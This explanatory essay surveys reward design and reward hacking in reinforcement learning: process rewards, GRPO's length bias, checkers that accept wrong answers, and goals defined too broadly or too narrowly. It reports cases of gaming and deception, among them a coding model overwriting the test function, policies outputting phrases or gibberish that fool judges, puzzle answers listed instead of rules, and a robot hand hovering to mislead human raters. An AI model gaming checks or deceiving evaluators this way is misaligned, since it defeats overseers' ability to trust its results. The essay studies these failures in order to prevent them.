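Filler earns a reward when the scorer asks whether a step is acceptable instead of what it contributes. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward each step for how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. They measure that chance with a separate model, called the prover, which tries to finish the solution from different points. If $Q^\mu$ is the prover's chance of success after a given step, the reward for step $h$ is

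$$A^\mu_h = Q^\mu_h - Q^\mu_{h-1}$$

During training, a scoring model predicts how much each step changes the prover's chance of success. Suppose that chance starts at 0.2 and goes to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 over three steps. The rewards are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5, which add up to the overall rise of 0.7. Twenty steps that only restate the question add no reward because they leave the chance unchanged.

Rewarding each step by the prover's chance of solving the problem would be a mistake, because steps that make no progress would also earn reward. If a strong prover can already solve the problem 90% of the time, each restatement of the question would earn 0.9. When Setlur and colleagues trained models on this kind of reward with strong provers, the models only rephrased the question.

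Rewarding a step for how much it changes the prover's chance of success works only if the prover is of suitable strength. A prover that is too weak fails from every point, and one that is too strong succeeds from every point, so the change is close to zero in both cases. Using the model being trained as its own prover doesn't help, because the resulting update is the same as with an outcome reward alone.

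One way to adjust the prover's strength is to give a model $K$ attempts and count a success if any of them works. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one does is $1-(1-p)^K$. A step that raises $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2 receives a reward of 0.10 with one attempt, about 0.25 with four, and only 0.03 with 32. Four attempts worked best when Setlur and colleagues used the scores to search for solutions. In reinforcement learning, a prover with 2 billion parameters was best even for training a model with 9 billion.

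Adding these rewards to the outcome reward raised accuracy by more than 7% over the outcome reward alone, and training needed about a sixth as many samples. This is good evidence that step rewards can speed up learning, but not that they prevent bad methods. Setlur and colleagues deliberately don't require steps to be correct, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to find an answer. A reward for progress can therefore reinforce a bad method if the check on the final answer accepts the result. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 would count as progress because it leads straight to the accepted answer.

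### Spreading one reward over many tokens

An outcome reward is given once per response, but training has to adjust the probability of every token in the response. The rule for spreading the reward across tokens can favour some responses over others that earn the same reward.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used training method that samples several responses to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then also divides by the response's length, so each token in response $i$ has the weight

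$$\frac{1}{|o_i|}\cdot\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward and $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens. Suppose two of eight responses are right. Before the division by length, each right response has a value of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

| Response | Weight per token at 100 tokens | Weight per token at 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.0173 | +0.0017 |
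| Wrong | −0.0058 | −0.0006 |

A wrong response of 100 tokens receives ten times as large a penalty per token as one of 1,000 tokens. Training therefore favours longer responses among the wrong ones and shorter responses among the right ones. If every response in the group is wrong, their rewards all equal the average and the model learns nothing from them, so the bias affects only problems that the model sometimes solves.

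Liu, Chen and colleagues identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). They found the same division in five open-source programs for PPO, an older method whose published formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from the first stage of training, where every text sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

The responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero grew steadily longer during training, which many researchers took as a sign of developing reasoning ability. Liu and colleagues argue that some of the growth may have come from the division by length. They trained a small model on MATH with standard GRPO and with a version that removes both divisions. Responses grew at first under both methods. Under standard GRPO they kept growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving, while the corrected version limited this later growth. The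 corrected version also made wrong answers substantially shorter on the tests without reducing accuracy.

Two further studies support parts of this account. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both right and wrong responses produced longer outputs than training on right ones alone, as expected if the weak penalty on long wrong responses causes the extra length. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated an experiment with the corrected method and found the same performance trends, so the bias seems to affect length more than accuracy.

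Discounting would create a different preference about length. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* reports that nearly all developers of language models set the discount factor to 1, and suggests a lower value as a simple way to shorten responses. But if wrong answers earned −1 instead of 0, a lower value would also penalize long wrong answers less than short ones.

### Partial credit for code and mazes

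The coding experiment by Wong, Engels and Nanda, published in November 2026, compared dense and sparse rewards in a task with a known loophole. The language model Qwen3-4B had to solve programming problems, but it could also replace the function that ran the tests and get full marks without a solution. Under the sparse reward, a program earned 3 for passing every test and nothing for passing only some. Under the dense reward, it earned a share of the 3 for each test passed. Both versions added 0.5 for code that compiled. The standard design was ten training runs of 400 updates each.

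The models began hacking slightly later under the dense reward, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They took longer to adopt the hack widely after its first instance, but no longer to discover it. Wong and colleagues attribute this to partial credit, which raises the average reward and so makes a hack stand out less. Suppose a group of sixteen responses contains one hack, three right programs and twelve wrong ones. If the wrong programs earn nothing, the hack's reward is 1.73 standard deviations above the average. If half of the wrong programs pass half the tests, it is only 1.44 above. By the end of training, the models hacked nearly the same amount under both rewards, and those trained with the dense reward were only slightly better at solving problems.

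This result counts against both sides of the dispute. The models should have ended up hacking less if dense rewards left less room for it, or more if every extra reward created a new opportunity. Neither happened, probably because the hack took over the tests and so earned the full reward of 3 however the designers divided the marks. But the experiment provides little evidence about process rewards, because its dense reward gave partial credit for results regardless of how the model reached them.

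The dense reward did cause a separate problem in two runs, where responses suddenly grew until all of them hit the length limit. One of these runs had no loophole to exploit. With the sparse reward, this happened only when Wong and colleagues had added a monitor to detect hacking. They think that, on some hard problems, partial credit led training to discourage partly correct programs more than long, useless ones. They consider GRPO's length bias a smaller factor, since it was also present in the runs with sparse rewards.

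*Wan-R1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards for a video model that solves a maze by generating a video of a ball moving through it. A program extracts the ball's path and compares it with the best route. The paper reports that a reward for only reaching the goal produced wasteful routes, because every successful route received the same amount. It gives no figures for that reward, but it does for two others. One gave credit only if the whole path matched the best route. The other added partial credit for the share of the route completed before the first mistake, so a path with its first error on the seventh of ten steps still received credit for 60% of the route.

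| Reward | Exact matches | Reached the goal | Excess path length (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 58.3% | 75.0% | 4.4 |
| Exact match and partial credit | 61.1% | 75.0% | 5.2 |

These results give little support to the paper's conclusion that sparse rewards provide too little signal. Before reinforcement learning, the model matched the best route in 33.3% of mazes, so the exact-match reward alone produced most of the improvement. The percentages are consistent with a test of 72 mazes, in which case partial credit added two exact matches. Partial credit also made the routes slightly less direct.

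The wasteful routes therefore came from defining success too broadly, not from giving the reward only at the end. The rewards for reaching the goal and for matching the best route are both sparse, but a route with a detour can earn only the first. The exact-match reward was usable because the model had already learned from demonstrations. Without demonstrations, the model produced no exact matches even with the full reward.

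The same study tested a learned judge, a model that assessed whether each video solved the maze. Training on its verdicts reduced exact matches to 11.1%, and in one case the judge gave a perfect score to a video with obvious glitches. A learned scorer can thus be exploitable even when it rewards each output only once. Gao and colleagues' score for whole solutions did no harm, but they also rewarded their model for the right answer.

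An extra reward can also guard against a loophole. The video model could improve its path score by removing walls in later frames, so the full reward gave a weight of 0.2 to keeping the maze unchanged and 0.5 to partial credit. In most types of maze, the layout stayed as stable as before or became more so. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, stability fell from 94.1% to 73.0%. The study does not establish the cause, but under these weights such a change could still raise the total reward, because a drop of that size lowers it by about 0.04, while one more correct step on a ten-step route adds 0.05.

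## Success defined too broadly

The learned judge in the maze study gave a perfect score to a video with obvious glitches. This was a false acceptance, meaning that an attempt passed the check although the designer would have rejected it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automated checkers, define the false-acceptance rate as the share of bad attempts that pass:

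$$\rho^+ = P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{the designer would reject})$$

The rate at which a checker accepts bad attempts depends on the policy as well as the checker. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 bad attempts and the checker accepts only the five that use a certain trick, a rate of 0.5%. Training reinforces whatever passed, including the trick. If the policy later uses the trick in 900 of every 1,000 bad attempts, the rate rises to 90% even though the checker has not changed.

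The definition of success that rewarded a flipped brick was too broad because it omitted a condition. A definition can also be too broad because it measures too small a part of the world, or because it relies on a checker that accepts anything that looks right.

### New screens in Pokémon

Whidden's *Pokémon Red* agent, which stayed in the starting town near animated water and flowers, earned its reward from a nearest-neighbour test. In the account that Dharna and colleagues print, the program shrank each screen and looked for the most similar one in its store. If $M$ is the set of stored screens, $d$ is a measure of difference and $\tau$ is the threshold, the agent earned a reward for screen $x$ when

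$$\min_{m \in M} d(x, m) > \tau$$

Whidden wanted the agent to travel, but the test also counted new screens that appeared while the agent stayed in place. A busy scene can produce many of these. If the water and the flowers each have four frames of animation and two passers-by can each stand in ten places, one spot produces 4 × 4 × 10 × 10 = 1,600 combinations.

Raising the threshold fixed this because each stored screen then ruled out a wider range of similar ones. Suppose the animations change a screen by up to 8 units and walking to a new area changes it by at least 30. With a threshold of 5, many of the 1,600 combinations earn a reward. With a threshold of 15, only the first one does, and the agent has to walk to a new area to earn another. A threshold of 35 would define success too narrowly, since some new areas would earn nothing.

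The higher threshold still measured only how much the screen changed, not whether the agent had moved. It worked because the animations changed the screen less than travelling did. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent given a description such as "flowers are present" instead of pixels would not have had this problem, but that it might then find an endless source of new descriptions.

### Traffic, epidemics and insulin

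A city that wants shorter journeys might measure speeds only on its highways, because measuring every road costs too much. Suppose a new policy saves 1,000 highway drivers 2 minutes each but delays 400 drivers on local streets by 10 minutes each. The city records a saving of 2,000 minutes, even though total travel time has risen by 2,000 minutes.

Pan and colleagues call this a scope error, meaning that the reward measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. They distinguish it from misweighting, where the reward includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance, and from ontological errors, where the reward substitutes a different quantity for the same idea. In their experiments, larger networks learned to stop a merging car on its ramp. This exploited an ontological error, because the reward used average speed in place of commuting time.

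| Setting | Flaw in the reward | Kind | True objective in larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No decline |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Misweighting | Sudden decline |
| Traffic | Speed in place of commuting time | Ontological | Sudden decline |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Sudden decline |
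| Epidemic | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Misweighting | No decline |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Ontological | Sudden decline |
| *Riverraid* | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No decline |
| *Riverraid* | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No decline |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Decline, not sudden |

Only one of the four misweighted rewards did harm, compared with four of the five that measured the wrong thing or covered too small an area. Nine rewards chosen by the researchers are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because a learner still loses some reward when it neglects an underweighted quantity, and none when the reward omits that quantity.

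In the epidemic simulation, the policy controlled social-distancing rules. Larger networks tightened them earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restriction low. Pan and colleagues counted this as worse because their true objective included the political cost of restricting people before an outbreak was visible. In the insulin simulation, larger networks gave patients more insulin and lowered their risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The true objective was cost, at $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, so preventing one visit justifies about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks used more than that for each visit they prevented. Some officials and patients would prefer what the larger networks did, so judging these two results as worse depends more on the researchers' choice of true objective than it does for the stopped car.

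Longer training could also do harm. In *Riverraid*, when the reward put too little weight on smooth movement, larger networks caused no decline in the true objective, but longer training first raised it and then lowered it. A designer also couldn't have relied on correlation to find the bad rewards, because in most cases the proxy and the true objective rose and fell together across episodes, even in policies that were exploiting the proxy.

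### Later tests of model size

Pan and colleagues trained small networks in simulators, and later results from much larger models are mixed on whether size makes exploitation worse. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a similar threshold in language models. Reward hacking appeared only in models large enough to show some understanding of the flawed evaluator when questioned directly. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), hacking instead became rarer as models grew, but a 32-billion-parameter model still had a hacking rate of 11.9% under an improved reward.

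*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical questions, with a weak language model checking each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of stronger models judged that larger models wrote better answers. But the panel also rejected a growing share of the criteria that the weak checker newly credited during training, and that share grew about as fast for large models as for small ones.

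The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not infer a general effect of model size from such comparisons, because the models also differ in training, prompting and design. It treats the DeepSeek comparison (exploit rates of 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero) as suggestive.

One plausible reason for the mixed results is that larger models are better at both the intended task and the exploit. In the traffic simulation, small networks could already merge, so extra capacity mainly helped larger ones find the exploit. On a task that small models can't do as intended, extra capacity may make the exploit unnecessary.

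### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an attempt to avoid writing reward rules. A person chose between pairs of short video clips, and those choices were used to train a reward model. The program selected more pairs for comparison where its uncertainty was highest. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, made in less than an hour.

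In another task, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The person judging the attempts saw a single camera view, which didn't directly show the distance between the hand and the object. They approved what looked like a grasp, and the reward model learned to give it high reward.

Relying on a single camera was also a kind of scope error, but in this case the policy earned reward by misleading human evaluators about whether it had grasped the object, which they did care about. The evaluators already knew what a grasp was but needed better evidence of one, so OpenAI drew thick white lines in the scene to help them estimate depth.

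### Checkers for language models

Much of the reinforcement learning that teaches language models mathematics and coding relies on an automatic checker. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An answer-matching checker uses fixed rules to compare the model's final answer with a known one, while a model-based checker uses another language model to judge the answer.

Checkers that use fixed rules tend to reject right answers, while language models used as checkers tend to accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison on 500 competition problems in which an answer-matching checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of the right ones. A language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers. Fixed rules can also be too broad. One audit found a checker that accepted any answer off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, as a tolerance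 of one part in ten thousand would. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) warns that a code checker which treats printed output as proof of correctness can reward a program that doesn't complete its task.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examined rule-based and model-based checkers in mathematics. Over 99% of the answers that the rules accepted were right, but the rules rejected about 14% of correct answers on average. Huang and colleagues therefore had a small language model recheck the answers that the rules rejected. Training with this combination raised the average score on six tests from 55.0 to 57.3.

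Training the second checker to judge more accurately raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62% on a fixed set of difficult answers. The share of its acceptances that were right rose from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 rounds of reinforcement learning, the reward rose sharply while a separate assessment by GPT-4o fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. The policy's best test score was 55.6, barely better than with the rules alone.

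Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of trick answer on many checkers. The worst was a small mathematics model, which accepted 77.9% of answers that merely contained an explanation-like phrase. But the tests didn't reliably predict what would happen in training. One checker accepted gibberish 20.8% of the time before extra training and 10.6% afterwards, yet only the later version collapsed. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit the earlier version. A checker that gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning accepted about 1% or fewer of the main tricks, and its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout training.

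### Frequent errors and exploitable errors

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts of false acceptances. In one, training tolerates them, and any hacking comes from habits the model already had. In the other, training amplifies them. Gupta and Joshi argue that much of the apparent conflict arises because studies examined different kinds of error.

Suppose first that the errors are random. If $\rho^-$ is the share of good answers that the checker rejects, a good answer earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a bad one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is

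$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If a grader accepts 20% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones, good answers earn 0.9 on average and bad ones 0.2. These errors shrink the gap from 1 to 0.7, which slows learning but doesn't change its direction. In one experiment in the survey, the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and the model still reached 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% under correct rewards. But another model collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

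Suppose a certain phrase gets bad answers accepted 78% of the time, and that without it the checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. A model that solves 40% of its problems gets an average reward of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48 per honest attempt, so it would get more by using the phrase. A model that solves 90% gets 0.83 honestly and would get less by using it. The phrase therefore offers the largest gain early in training, when the model solves few problems, and a model that adopts it may stop practising them, much as the robot arm stopped practising stacking.

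Controlled experiments show the same problem. When a checker accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy on arithmetic fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When the checker accepted any response starting with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy did not use a trigger that worked only half the time. Outside such staged tests, a policy trained against a language-model judge came to output "Thought Process:" 94.26% of the time.

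Some false acceptances seem to do little harm. In one study, faulty tests for simple Python problems raised the training reward by about 8 points while accuracy on better tests hardly changed. The errors didn't spread over 800 training steps, apparently because the policy had no easy way to produce more of them.

A correct answer and a wrongly accepted one both appear as a 1 in the reward record, so the record can't be used to tell them apart. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete training record doesn't help detect wrongly accepted answers. Its proposed correction requires someone to audit a sample of the responses and label them correctly.

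### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and lists which trains are eastbound. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains why, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual checker runs the rule on the same trains and checks whether it labels each one correctly. A model can therefore pass by writing that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on.

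To detect this, Helff and colleagues gave every train and car a new name and ran the same rule again. A rule about red cars still works, while a list of old names fails. The table gives results on the 250 hardest puzzles. Its last column adds the first two to estimate the score under the usual checker.

| Model | Passed both checks | Passed only the usual check | Score on the usual check |
|---|---|---|---|
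| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 puzzle | about 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 puzzles | about 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 puzzles | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 puzzles | about 77% |

The usual checker would have ranked the weakest model first. More reasoning effort helped GPT-5 mini find both real rules and the shortcut. Some lists were harder to spot because the model had written them as rules, with each car's name as a separate condition.

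None of the models without this kind of training took the shortcut. That comparison is suggestive at best, since Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three open OLMo models with such training didn't take the shortcut either. They got better evidence from a controlled experiment, in which they trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one on each check. Under the usual check, the reward and the score after renaming began to diverge at around step 250, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. When the reward came from the renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero.

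Renaming changes names but not colours or lengths, so a model could still describe each eastbound train by its unique combination of cars and join the descriptions with "or". That list would pass both checks, so the difference between their results wouldn't reveal it. Limiting the rule's length would help if the designer could choose a limit that didn't reject complicated but genuine rules.

### Adding conditions

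The natural fix for each of these failures is to add the missing condition, which often works for that particular failure. In the Pokémon project, it also led to a series of further rewards. GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym* reports that the agent ran away from every battle because only new sights earned a reward. Whidden then added a reward based on the total levels of its Pokémon.

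*Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025), a later project that included Whidden, rewarded new map coordinates instead of new screens, so the agent earned nothing by watching water. The project also cut the reward for levels to a quarter once the team's total level passed 22, to discourage endless fights with easy opponents. Because episodes had a fixed length, the agent still avoided battles and menus to save steps for collecting coordinates.

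Pleines and colleagues also rewarded healing. Restoring one Pokémon from no health to full health earned 2.5, as much as visiting 500 new squares, and there was no penalty for losing health. The agent that started with Bulbasaur exploited this reward and never reached the second city. But the researchers couldn't simply drop the extra rewards, because the agent reached none of their milestones without the one for visiting new squares.

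Dharna and colleagues recount a similar sequence in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The hiders first won by picking up a wall and running away with it forever. The designers then enclosed the area and penalized agents for leaving it. The hiders later learned to push the seekers' ramps out through a corner, and the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes. In StarCraft, agents trained without any shaping reward won by leaving the area in which the learners controlled them, after which the game's own program took over and fought the battle.

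A designer can write conditions only for failures that someone has seen or imagined. Krakovna and colleagues describe the rest as "details that simply never occurred to the designer". Each new condition also needs a measurement, which may have a loophole of its own. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that some developers add a language model to judge whether a response fulfils the intent of an instruction. The added judge uses memory and computing time, and it can also wrongly accept responses.

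Gupta and Joshi report that retraining judges on the meaningless phrases that had fooled them cut false acceptances during training from an average of 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses those acceptances had caused. But a new search then found phrases that fooled the retrained judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

For some tasks, designers can list every condition for success. The rules of Go define a win completely, so AlphaGo's designers had no further conditions to discover. A proof checker comes close, but it confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may mistranslate the original problem. For most tasks, nobody can tell whether the list is complete, although there are theorems that establish when an omission from the reward must matter.

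### A penalty in the cleaning gridworld

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a world small enough to enumerate completely. A robot moves on a 5-by-5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin one unit at a time or hide it under a rug. The proxy is a sensor's count of the cells that don't look dirty, and the true objective is the number of units delivered to the bin.

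Osei trained one agent with a reward based on changes in the sensor's count. A second agent had the same reward but also received a penalty of 2 each time it covered dirt, and another 2 if the episode ended while it was carrying dirt. Both agents received a potential-based shaping reward for moving towards their next target.

| Final policy | Sensor only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor's count (at most 24) | 23 | 23 |
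| Units delivered (out of 4) | 0 | 2 |
| Times it covered dirt | 2 | 0 |

The sensor's count was the same for both agents, so it gave no sign of the improvement. Osei proved that the penalized events account exactly for the difference between the proxy and the true objective:

$$\text{rise in the sensor's count} = \text{units delivered} + \text{penalized events}$$

When a cell stops looking dirty, the robot has delivered the dirt, covered it or kept hold of it, and the last two count as penalized events. If a rule capped those events at $K$ per episode, the number of deliveries would be at least the rise in the number of clean-looking cells minus $K$. Osei didn't train an agent under such a cap. A robot that did nothing would also satisfy the cap, but the number of clean-looking cells wouldn't rise and the robot would deliver no dirt.

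The penalty worked less well than the table suggests. Osei writes that the second agent no longer abandoned dirt, but the paper's check of the equation lists a rise of 3, two deliveries and one penalized event. Since the agent covered nothing, it must have picked up a unit and never delivered it. The timing of the penalty may have contributed. Picking up dirt earns 1 immediately, while the penalty for keeping it arrives only at the last step. At Osei's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that arrives 30 steps later counts for about 0.43. Ignoring shaping, picking up dirt and never delivering it therefore yields a higher discounted return than leaving it alone whenever more than 13 steps remain.

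Besides the penalty, the second agent had help from longer training (800 episodes instead of 500) and from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each batch of its training data. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and deliveries fell back towards the first agent's level. All the training used a single arrangement of dirt, so the result may not carry over to other arrangements.

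Osei's equation holds because the robot has only two ways to raise the count without delivering dirt, and the penalty covers both. If the robot could also knock the sensor out of position so that a dirty cell looked empty, the count would rise by one with no delivery and no penalty.

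## Success defined too narrowly

A condition that closes a loophole can also reject attempts the designer would consider good. The false rejection rate, $\rho^-$, is the share of good attempts that fail the check.

Training tends to hide a checker's wrongful rejections. Suppose that early in training, 100 of every 1,000 good attempts use an unusual method and the checker rejects them all, a false-rejection rate of 10%. Those attempts earn no reward, so the policy makes fewer of them. If only one good attempt in 1,000 uses the method later, the rate falls to 0.1% even though the checker hasn't changed. Wrongly rejected methods are therefore harder to notice than wrongly accepted tricks, which become more common as training rewards them.

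A narrow definition of success can cause the designer to lose a useful behaviour without anyone knowing. It can also reduce the reward for honest work so much that a policy gets more reward by cheating.

### Unconventional moves

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. Move 37 of the second game was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge, though players learn to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth. Dharna and colleagues reprint an interview in which David Silver of DeepMind recalled that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo went on to win the game.

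AlphaGo could learn unconventional moves because its reward depended only on who won. Knox points out that if the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the average return is the probability of winning, so style of play matters only through its effect on that probability. Suppose the designers had also added a bonus of 0.01 for each move that a panel of experts approved. An unconventional move that raised the chance of winning from 50% to 50.5% would gain 0.005 in average return but lose the 0.01 bonus, so training would discourage it. A hundred approved moves would add as much reward as a win.

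A bonus for following convention can discourage good strategies as well as bad play. In poker, people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot, and rarely as much as one and a half times the pot. The program Libratus, which beat top professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around $10,000 on a pot of $100 or $200. Noam Brown, who led its development, told an interviewer that strong players had long dismissed such bets because weak players made them for no good reason. A rule against them would have prevented many mistakes, but it would also have excluded a strategy that professionals have since adopted.

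Whether rejecting a strategy is a mistake can also depend on how much risk the designer will accept. Diplodocus, a program from Meta, plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players can't talk. As Germany, traditionally a land power, it built a navy and relied on France not to attack its weak western border. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, found this extremely effective and thinks experienced players could improve their average results by copying it, but doesn't play the full opening because it stakes the whole game on one alliance. A designer who wanted consistent results might reject it for the same reason.

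### A walker that doesn't use its feet

In a common robotics benchmark, a simulated humanoid has to walk forward as fast as possible. Designers usually end the episode when the humanoid's torso drops below a set height. This saves computing time, and Dharna and colleagues explain that it also makes learning easier. Without this cutoff, if the humanoid walked well for ten seconds and then thrashed on the ground, the penalties for wasted energy would reduce the return that follows its good steps.

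In 2024, Batra and colleagues removed the height rule to see which gaits would appear. Their algorithm rewarded new ways of moving instead of speed alone, and sorted gaits by the share of time each foot spent on the ground. They had assumed that no gait could keep both feet off the ground the whole time. The robot immediately fell over, then used its hips to push itself along with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

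The algorithm found this gait while searching for variety, and ordinary training for speed might not have found it. But the height rule would have ended an episode before the robot could make any progress with this gait.

Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the flipped Lego brick at opposite ends of a spectrum and say that there is no objective way to distinguish between such solutions. The hip gait's place on that spectrum depends on the robot's purpose. It could be a valuable discovery for a robot that has to keep moving after damaging its feet, but it is a loophole in a reward for forward movement if the robot has to climb stairs or carry a tray. If the benchmark is only for comparing learning algorithms, Krakovna and colleagues would count even a loophole as a good sign, because the algorithm has found a new way to achieve the stated objective.

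The gait also has to work outside the simulator. Krakovna and colleagues mention another simulated robot that learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground by exploiting a simulator bug. If the humanoid's hips slide only because the simulated floor has too little friction, the gait is useless for a real robot. A designer could check this by varying the friction or building the robot, but neither test would show whether a robot that slides on its hips is acceptable.

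An unusual method is easier to classify as a loophole when it gives a bad result. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to build a circuit that oscillated steadily at 25,000 cycles per second, without the capacitors that normally regulate the rhythm. One circuit got a near-perfect score by acting as a radio receiver and amplifying signals from nearby computers. Its frequency fluctuated rapidly but looked stable in the 2-millisecond sample used for scoring. A test with a longer sample could have rejected this circuit without ruling out any particular design.

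A height rule can also exclude useful movements while allowing undesirable ones. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) trained a simulated humanoid mainly on forward speed and tried two rules, one ending an episode when the head came within 0.9 metres of the feet and the other when it came within 1.1 metres of the ground. Either rule would exclude a useful crawl, yet the humanoid still learned gaits that the paper calls "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory".

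### Rewarding results or methods

Knox advises designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", and reports similar advice from two standard textbooks. Russell and Norvig recommend measuring what the designer wants achieved instead of how the designer thinks the agent should behave. Sutton and Barto say almost the same thing, and add that knowledge about good behaviour belongs in the learner's starting policy or starting estimates.

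In one of Knox's examples, an agent on a grid receives 0 for each move towards the goal and −1 for any other move. This works only if the designer knows which moves lead to the goal. Suppose the goal is six squares to the east, behind a wall the designer has forgotten, and only eastward moves count as progress. An agent that walks into the wall forever scores 0, while one that takes a detour of four squares north, six east and four south scores −8. If every move earned −1 until the agent reached the goal, the detour would score −14 and walking into the wall would score lower the longer it went on. This reward favours the detour even if the designer doesn't know about the wall.

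Putting human knowledge into the starting policy is safer than putting it into the reward because training can change the policy. AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself, discovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries. It later dropped some of them in favour of its own, which top players now study. If the reward had included a bonus for the standard sequences, the program would have lost reward by dropping them.

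Designers often ignore the textbooks' advice. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and found that 13 included rewards meant to guide behaviour, for example by encouraging the car to stay near the centre of its lane. A car has to leave the centre to pass a broken-down van. If it loses 0.1 reward per step while passing and passing takes 50 steps, it loses 5 in total. If the reward for reaching its destination is 4, the car would get more total reward by waiting behind the van.

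Sometimes the method matters as well as the result. A car should not arrive quickly by running red lights, for example. Designers can handle some of these cases by counting side effects as part of the result, so that the reward covers danger to other people as well as arrival time. This doesn't help when the method itself is unacceptable. For example, a lender may be forbidden to use an applicant's nationality even if it predicts repayment perfectly and nothing else about the decision changes.

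One way to separate a requirement from a hint is to imagine a method that breaks the restriction but achieves the same result with the same resources and no side effects. If the designer would still object to that method, the restriction belongs in the definition of success. By this test, the ban on using nationality belongs there, but staying in the centre of the lane does not, because a designer cares about it only as a way to avoid collisions.

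Rewarding results also works only if someone can measure them. Where nobody can, the best option may be to approve steps that look sensible, as MONA does.

### When strict tests favour shortcuts

Defining success too narrowly can make cheating score better than honest work when it otherwise wouldn't. Suppose a coding model's honest attempts are correct 30% of the time, but the tests reject 40% of correct programs. Honest attempts then pass 0.30 × 0.60 = 18% of the time. If a shortcut, such as code that recognises likely test inputs and returns the expected outputs, passes 25% of the time, training will favour the shortcut. If the tests accepted every correct program, honest attempts would pass 30% of the time and training would favour them.

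If $q$ is the chance that an honest attempt is right and $s$ is the chance that the shortcut passes, honest work earns more only when

$$q\,(1-\rho^-) > s$$

This assumes that the tests reject every wrong program written in good faith. In the example, the shortcut does better than honest attempts if the tests reject more than one sixth of correct programs. The answer-matching rules that Huang and colleagues examined in mathematics rejected about 14% of correct answers. At that rate, honest attempts would barely beat the shortcut, at 25.8% against 25%. If the tests rejected 40% of correct programs, honest attempts would have to be correct about 42% of the time to beat the shortcut.

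When tests reject correct solutions, they reduce the reward for solving the task as intended. A shortcut written to fit the tests still earns the same reward, so these false rejections slow learning and also make the shortcut relatively more rewarding.

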